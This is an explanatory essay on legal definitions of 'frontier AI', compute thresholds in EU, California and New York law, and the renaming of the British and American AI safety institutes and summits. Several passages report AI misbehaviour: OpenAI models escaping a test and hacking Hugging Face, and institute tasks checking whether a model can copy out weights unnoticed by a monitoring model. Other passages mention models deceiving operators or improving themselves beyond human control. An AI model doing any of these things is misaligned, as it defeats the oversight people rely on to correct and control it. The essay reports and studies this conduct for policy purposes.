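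"Foundation model" is an older and broader term than "frontier AI". More than 100 researchers, most of them at Stanford, introduced it in 2021 for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A model is still a foundation model after better ones appear and it is no longer at the frontier. The European Parliament used "foundation model" in its 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, but the final text uses "general-purpose AI model", which refers to the range of tasks a model can do competently.

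People often use these terms interchangeably, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review that collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. This can cause trouble in court, because judges in many countries give a legal term its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists mean by it. Legislators can avoid the problem by defining the term in the law itself, as all the laws discussed here do.

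### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act imposes some duties, mainly on documentation and copyright, on nearly all general-purpose models. It adds heavier duties for models "with systemic risk", meaning those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also add a model below that threshold after considering factors such as its test results and number of users.

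California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a "frontier developer". Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large frontier developers" and must meet additional requirements.

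According to National Law Review, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report and tell the state about safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they manage catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using their own models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments, including a $500 million revenue test, that brought it much closer to California's law.

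| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| Training computation | Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes systemic risk | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of company | No test | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million |
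| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports | Publish a safety plan |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on severity, under a code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases | 72 hours |
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois has passed a law on frontier AI too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). There is less regulation at the federal level. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER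 Act. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would set a federal floor for AI legislation and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more powerful versions of itself, as a new category of catastrophic risk.

### How a leading model can miss the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on how the company's models had improved, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used considerably less, according to Kaplan. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes training after a model's initial run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

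A model's ability depends on how efficiently its developer uses computation as well as on the amount. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations using older methods. A rival has methods that get four times as much out of each operation, and uses only 5 × 10²⁵. In terms of the older methods, the rival's model is worth:

4 × 5 × 10²⁵ = 2 × 10²⁶ operations

The rival's model will probably be better, but it was trained with half the computing power that California's definition requires, so only the other model is legally a frontier model.

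Later training can take a model over a law's computation threshold if the law counts that training. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes the developer makes afterwards. The preamble to the EU's Act likewise counts all computation used to improve the model before release, including to generate artificial training data.

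Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is harder to deal with. The small model gains some of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. SB 53's counting rule doesn't mention distillation. New York's June 2025 text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model cost more than $5 million to produce.

Legislators also have to decide how to treat a company that modifies another company's model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes a definition that counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. A start-up that slightly adjusts a giant model is therefore not a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a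 provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The table applies these rules to five invented models.

| Model | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, older methods, no longer among the best | Presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model |
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations, newer methods, the best available | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
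| 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then 3 × 10²⁵ more from the same developer | Presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model, at 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total |
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations, distilled from a frontier model | Presumed to have systemic risk | Apparently not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then 10²³ more from a different company | The second company has no new duties | The second company is not a frontier developer |

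Anthropic may still be covered by California's SB 53, because a company that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A commenter replying to backslashN guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than that. If so, the company must still publish its framework, but it doesn't have to give the state a transparency report on each smaller model, even one that leads the field. A developer whose models all stayed below that threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

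OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules didn't cover the incident because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

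SB 53 treats loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Even a similar break-in by a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations might therefore not have had to be reported, unless it met another part of the definition.

### Would another definition work better?

McCandlish wants the threshold for large developers lowered to 10²⁵ operations, the EU's figure, and Anthropic has recommended this since June 2026. McCandlish says the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures. California's revenue test would also keep the heaviest duties off small companies if the threshold fell.

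But a lower threshold would also catch many models that nobody would call frontier. In the earlier example, a threshold of 4 × 10²⁵ operations would catch the rival's leading model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵. It would also catch a model trained with the same number of operations and the older methods, even though that computation would be worth only a quarter as much. No threshold based on computation alone can separate two such models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

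American export rules in the 1990s used a similar threshold, initially defining a "high-performance computer" as one capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, while the rules became less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why legislators keep using computation anyway. Developers can measure it and can estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. They can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. But computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be wrong. Definitions of GMOs and nanomaterials have the same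 problem, since they also rely on criteria that are easier to check than danger.

The paper compares two versions of SB 1047, an earlier California bill. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model from 2024. It would therefore have covered models trained with fewer operations as methods improved. The final version replaced the performance test with a cost test, so a model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Under that version, some large models would have fallen outside the law as computing became cheaper.

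The May 2024 wording would probably have covered the Claude models that led the field with less than 10²⁶ operations. But few, if any, models of that size existed in 2024, so developers would have had little to compare theirs with. The standard was also fixed at 2024 performance. As methods improved, cheap and unremarkable models would have met it, making the "frontier" category too broad rather than too narrow.

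A test of capability would also have to specify how long the model may work. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, shows that AI agents can do harder tasks if testers let them use more computation while they run. This extra computation doesn't count towards a training threshold, since the model hasn't changed. A regulator who allowed only a short run could conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

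Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies use it to set common limits on progress. Loss falls with better methods as well as more computation, so it would have shown the efficient models' progress. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code, and Kaplan thinks this is one reason it would be incomplete as a limit.

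The EU's approach seems the most sensible of those in force, because the amount of computation triggers scrutiny but doesn't alone determine how the law treats a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computation in roughly this way, as a first filter for choosing which models officials should examine more closely. The drawback is that a developer below 10²⁵ operations can't be certain that the Commission will leave its model alone, whereas a developer below 10²⁶ in California can be certain that the state will.

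### The case against the word

Gina Helfrich argues in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that people should reject the term "frontier AI". The word "frontier" has colonial overtones, since settlers used it for land where other people already lived. The term also draws attention to possible future dangers and away from harms that AI causes now, and the companies that would be regulated helped to popularise it.

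Events in 2023 support the point about companies. Their employees co-wrote the paper that brought the term into policy, and the Forum's definition covered only models better than those the companies already sold. But the word has not clearly brought them lighter rules. The state laws that use "frontier" single out their most expensive products, and OpenAI opposed SB 53.

*How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* makes a similar historical argument, that talk of frontiers gave Americans "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". This is a fair description of the metaphor, but it doesn't follow that legislators who hear "frontier" become more willing to leave companies alone, and the laws that use the word suggest otherwise. The word may still influence how engineers and investors see their work, but statutes can't show that.

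The complaint about present harms is the most serious for policy. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that rules should follow specific harms, because a chatbot that talks to children and an algorithm that sets prices need different rules. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not help with either. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit's narrow focus had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

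California's record gives some reason to doubt that frontier laws crowd out others. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes, privacy, fraud and workers alongside those on frontier models. The governor's office wants the list to sound impressive, and nobody knows what legislators would have done with the time they spent on SB 53. Still, a state with a large legislative staff can evidently work on both. The complaint about crowding out is stronger for a two-day summit, which has much less room on its agenda.

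Defenders of a narrow category reply that it spares small developers from heavy obligations. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". They first set the threshold at $100 million and later raised it to $500 million. This is a good reason for a narrow scope, but a law could have the same scope under any name.

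The revenue test can also exempt a well-funded company from the heaviest duties because it has no sales. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised $2 billion before it had a product. A company like that could train a model far above 10²⁶ operations and still be treated as a small developer, although it could easily afford to comply.

The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* takes a position between Helfrich and the defenders. It calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given time, but warns that AI governance shouldn't deal only with them.

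### What did the word itself change?

American officials and legislators have used four different names for the models they sought to regulate, but they decided which models to cover almost entirely by the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations in training. Biden's executive order called them "dual-use foundation models", a 2025 federal framework for export controls "controlled models", SB 1047 "covered models", and SB 53 "frontier models". The measures had different duties and exceptions, but a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have fallen below the threshold in all of them.

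Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Both bills had "frontier" in their titles, so the word doesn't explain the different outcomes. The bills differed much more in the duties they set. SB 1047 would have required safeguards, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information. Newsom also objected in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could miss smaller ones that were equally dangerous, and SB 53 has the same limitation.

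The word probably had more influence earlier, by suggesting that the most advanced models needed their own rules. Once the Bletchley papers and the companies were using the phrase, it was natural to write a bill about a few large developers. But the idea did not depend on the word, since Biden's order and the EU's Act concentrated on much the same models without calling them frontier models. The legislators who passed SB 53 acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and could need further legislation.

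The mismatch between the two meanings also allows a new form of strategic polysemy, in which a company advertises its latest release as a frontier model in the ordinary sense and correctly tells a regulator that it isn't one. Anthropic instead published its figures and asked for a lower threshold. Most companies keep their training computation secret, so outsiders usually can't tell which of their models the law covers.

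The word "frontier" does have one legal effect of its own in SB 53. A clause reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend any changes needed so that "frontier model" applies to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Officials must therefore judge the number in the definition by the ordinary meaning of "frontier". If SB 53 had kept the name "covered model", the review would have needed some other standard.

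However, the department can only recommend changes to the definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change them by regulation, but under the final law only the Legislature can. Legislators may prefer a broader change than a new threshold. In November 2026, a report for Newsom proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The department's first review is due by January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's figures are a strong reason to recommend either a lower threshold or an added test of capability.

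## Does renaming a safety institute or summit change its work?

In 2025 Britain and the United States took "safety" out of the names of their government AI institutes. The British institute dropped bias from its remit but expanded its research on loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system. The American institute's new remit gave more weight to foreign competition, but officials had begun to change its priorities before they changed its name. The hosts of international AI summits also dropped "safety" from the titles, but the hosts' aims explain the summits' statements better than the titles do.

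### Which harms count as "AI safety"?

People disagree about whether "AI safety" means preventing all harm from AI or mainly preventing catastrophes. In Britain, these concerns had different supporters well before the institute existed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how legislators and regulators in the late 2010s focused on unfair results from existing systems, while the emerging AI safety movement worried about severe harm from future ones. In 2018 a House of Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines but judged the real risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

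In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. The field would then include studies of racial bias in hiring software as well as studies of whether a model deceives its operators. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition but in practice treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They argue that a field's boundaries matter because they affect who works together and which experts politicians consult.

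People who prefer a narrower meaning of "safety" fear that a field responsible for every harm would neglect catastrophic risks, since only harms that have already happened have victims who can complain. There is also a practical argument for dividing the work. In its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the British government said the 2023 summit would focus on misuse and loss of control, and noted that bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already addressing other harms.

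Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each effort on its merits, so a funder could accept their definition and still spend most of its money on catastrophic risks because the possible harm is so large. Their case is persuasive for a whole field but less helpful to an institute with a few dozen specialists, which has to leave some harms to others whatever its name is.

### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

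On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The team had already had three names in 2023: the Foundation Model Taskforce, the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute. After the team took its third name, the Center for AI Safety wrote in *National Institutions for AI Safety* that the team's purpose had always been the same.

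According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute's fourth name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Yet in the same announcement, the government created a team to study criminal misuse of AI and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

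That narrowed the institute's official remit. In the 2023 launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, UK ministers had promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* therefore calls the change a significant departure from the original mandate. Although the institute no longer covered bias, the government continued to work on it. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the new name was announced, Kyle (2025) explained that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as a scheme that supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

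The table compares the plans in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the technology department (DSIT), with those in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. The trade association techUK (2025) dates the agenda to May 6, 2025. The staff figures come from an AI Safety Institute progress report and DSIT's annual report for 2025–26.

| | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
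|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation | Cyber-attacks, dual-use science, other crime |
| Loss of control | One of four areas for evaluation | Evaluation of autonomous systems, plus research on alignment and control |
| Effects on society | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, democracy | Manipulation, and risks from the wide use of AI in society and the economy |
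| Technical staff | 23 in early 2024 | More than 100 in 2025–26 |

Bias is the clearest omission from the later list. But these documents describe plans and don't show how much research on bias the institute had done before 2025, so the practical loss may have been small. Other work on social effects continued. For example, the AI Security Institute's 2026 home page features a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

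Research on loss of control continued after the name change. Kyle warned in his letter that some risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The research agenda describes 50 tasks for testing whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system has to do a legitimate job while copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) without a second AI model noticing.

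The AI Security Institute also has an alignment team. In *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, published the day after the agenda, the team said it was concerned with AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action on their own and outside human control. By February 2026 the institute had chosen 60 outside projects for its Alignment Project, a fund that new partners had helped raise to £27 million.

*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* gave a different interpretation of the renaming, citing the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. The announcement did emphasise that partnership, but Kyle's letter described it as existing work that would continue. DSIT's 2023 paper had also said that "both AI safety and security are in scope", so the new name gave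 more prominence to an interest the institute already had.

### Did the name "security" protect the British institute?

The timing suggests a political reason for the change. Three days before Kyle's announcement, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British institute needed good relations with American companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute can't legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. A name that the new American administration disliked could have made that goodwill harder to keep.

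The institute's description of its research fits this explanation. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes the Alignment Project as research on how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security". The word "security" is convenient because it may make a defence minister think of hostile states and an alignment researcher think of a model that resists its operators. But the institute didn't hide its interest in safety, and its research agenda still called it the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research".

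Kyle gave a different reason, that the name would match what the public expected of the institute. Nobody has shown that ministers would have cut alignment research under the old name. Civil servants' advice from early 2025 would be the best evidence of whether ministers feared an American reaction. For now, protecting that research is a plausible motive. The change resembles British researchers' adoption of the term "intelligent knowledge-based systems" after the Lighthill survey, except that the institute in 2025 had not lost its funding.

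The institute's growth is not good evidence that the new name brought in money or staff. In early 2024 it already aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year. Its largest recent funding increase was an additional £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced this money in October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing.

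The institute's findings gave ministers another reason to spend more. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had found a doubling time of under five months, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). An institute with "safety" in its name could have published the same figures and made the same case for funding.

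When British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, they were announcing a modest narrowing of its work that they had decided on at the same time. They could have told it to stop working on bias without renaming it, but the word "security" made that decision easier to explain, since few people think of biased hiring software as a security risk.

### How the American institute changed

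Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on June 3, 2025, that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). This was an odd criticism of the institute, which had no power to regulate companies and tested their models by voluntary agreement. Carvao (2025) also found the statement's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised to free innovators from national security standards while ensuring that AI met them.

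CAISI kept some of the old institute's main functions. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also stay within NIST, the standards agency that had housed the institute (NIST, 2025). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the result as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

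But Lutnick's task list also differed from the British one. CAISI was to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation by other governments. The list included neither bias nor loss of control. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". CAISI could take that as a reason to set aside loss of control, which nobody has yet seen, but it doesn't have to, since researchers can demonstrate in an experiment that a model deceives its operators.

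The American institute kept testing models after it was renamed CAISI, but part of that testing now served the competition with China. In late 2024 the American and British institutes released joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models in biology, cyber-attacks and software development. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. Lutnick's statement gave no figures for CAISI's budget or staff, so it doesn't show whether he expected the centre to do more work or less.

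The institute's priorities began to change before its name did, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In March 2025, when the name still included "safety", Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new research agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". The June renaming therefore mainly announced a policy that the administration had already adopted, although the new list of tasks made the policy more specific.

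The new name may also have helped the institute survive by letting the administration keep a useful body without appearing to endorse Biden's policy. MacKenzie attributes its survival to support from industry, the public and both political parties. That support might have been enough for it to survive as the AI Safety Institute, though its tasks would probably have changed in much the same way.

### Summits on safety, action and impact

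The first of the international summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit and focused on "frontier AI". Its declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. According to the UK government's summary, participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. They also discussed threats to democracy, human rights and equality.

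The next meeting, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit. Ministers there discussed severe risks in more detail, including AI systems that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Although their statement still had "AI safety" in its title, dropping "safety" from a summit's name evidently doesn't prevent governments from discussing catastrophe.

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The final statement praised the work on safety at Bletchley and Seoul but named no catastrophic risk, and dealt more with access to AI, sustainability and jobs. Britain and the United States declined to sign. One of the British government's complaints was that the statement did too little to address national security. Shortly afterwards, Britain put "security" in the name of its own institute. India made "safe and trusted AI" one of seven themes at its AI Impact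 Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026. Other themes included science, skills and access to computing resources.

The host government usually chooses the title and leads the drafting, so its priorities can change both. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted poorer countries to benefit from AI. They would probably have promoted these aims even at a meeting called a safety summit. The title may have affected who attended and what they prepared to discuss, but comparing four summits with different hosts can't separate that effect from the hosts' priorities.

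By late 2026 political leaders were again talking about loss of control. In September, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the British institute's directors, warned about AI that improves itself without human involvement. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the directors' view that "current safety techniques have significant limitations".

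Burnham published the letter and promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.
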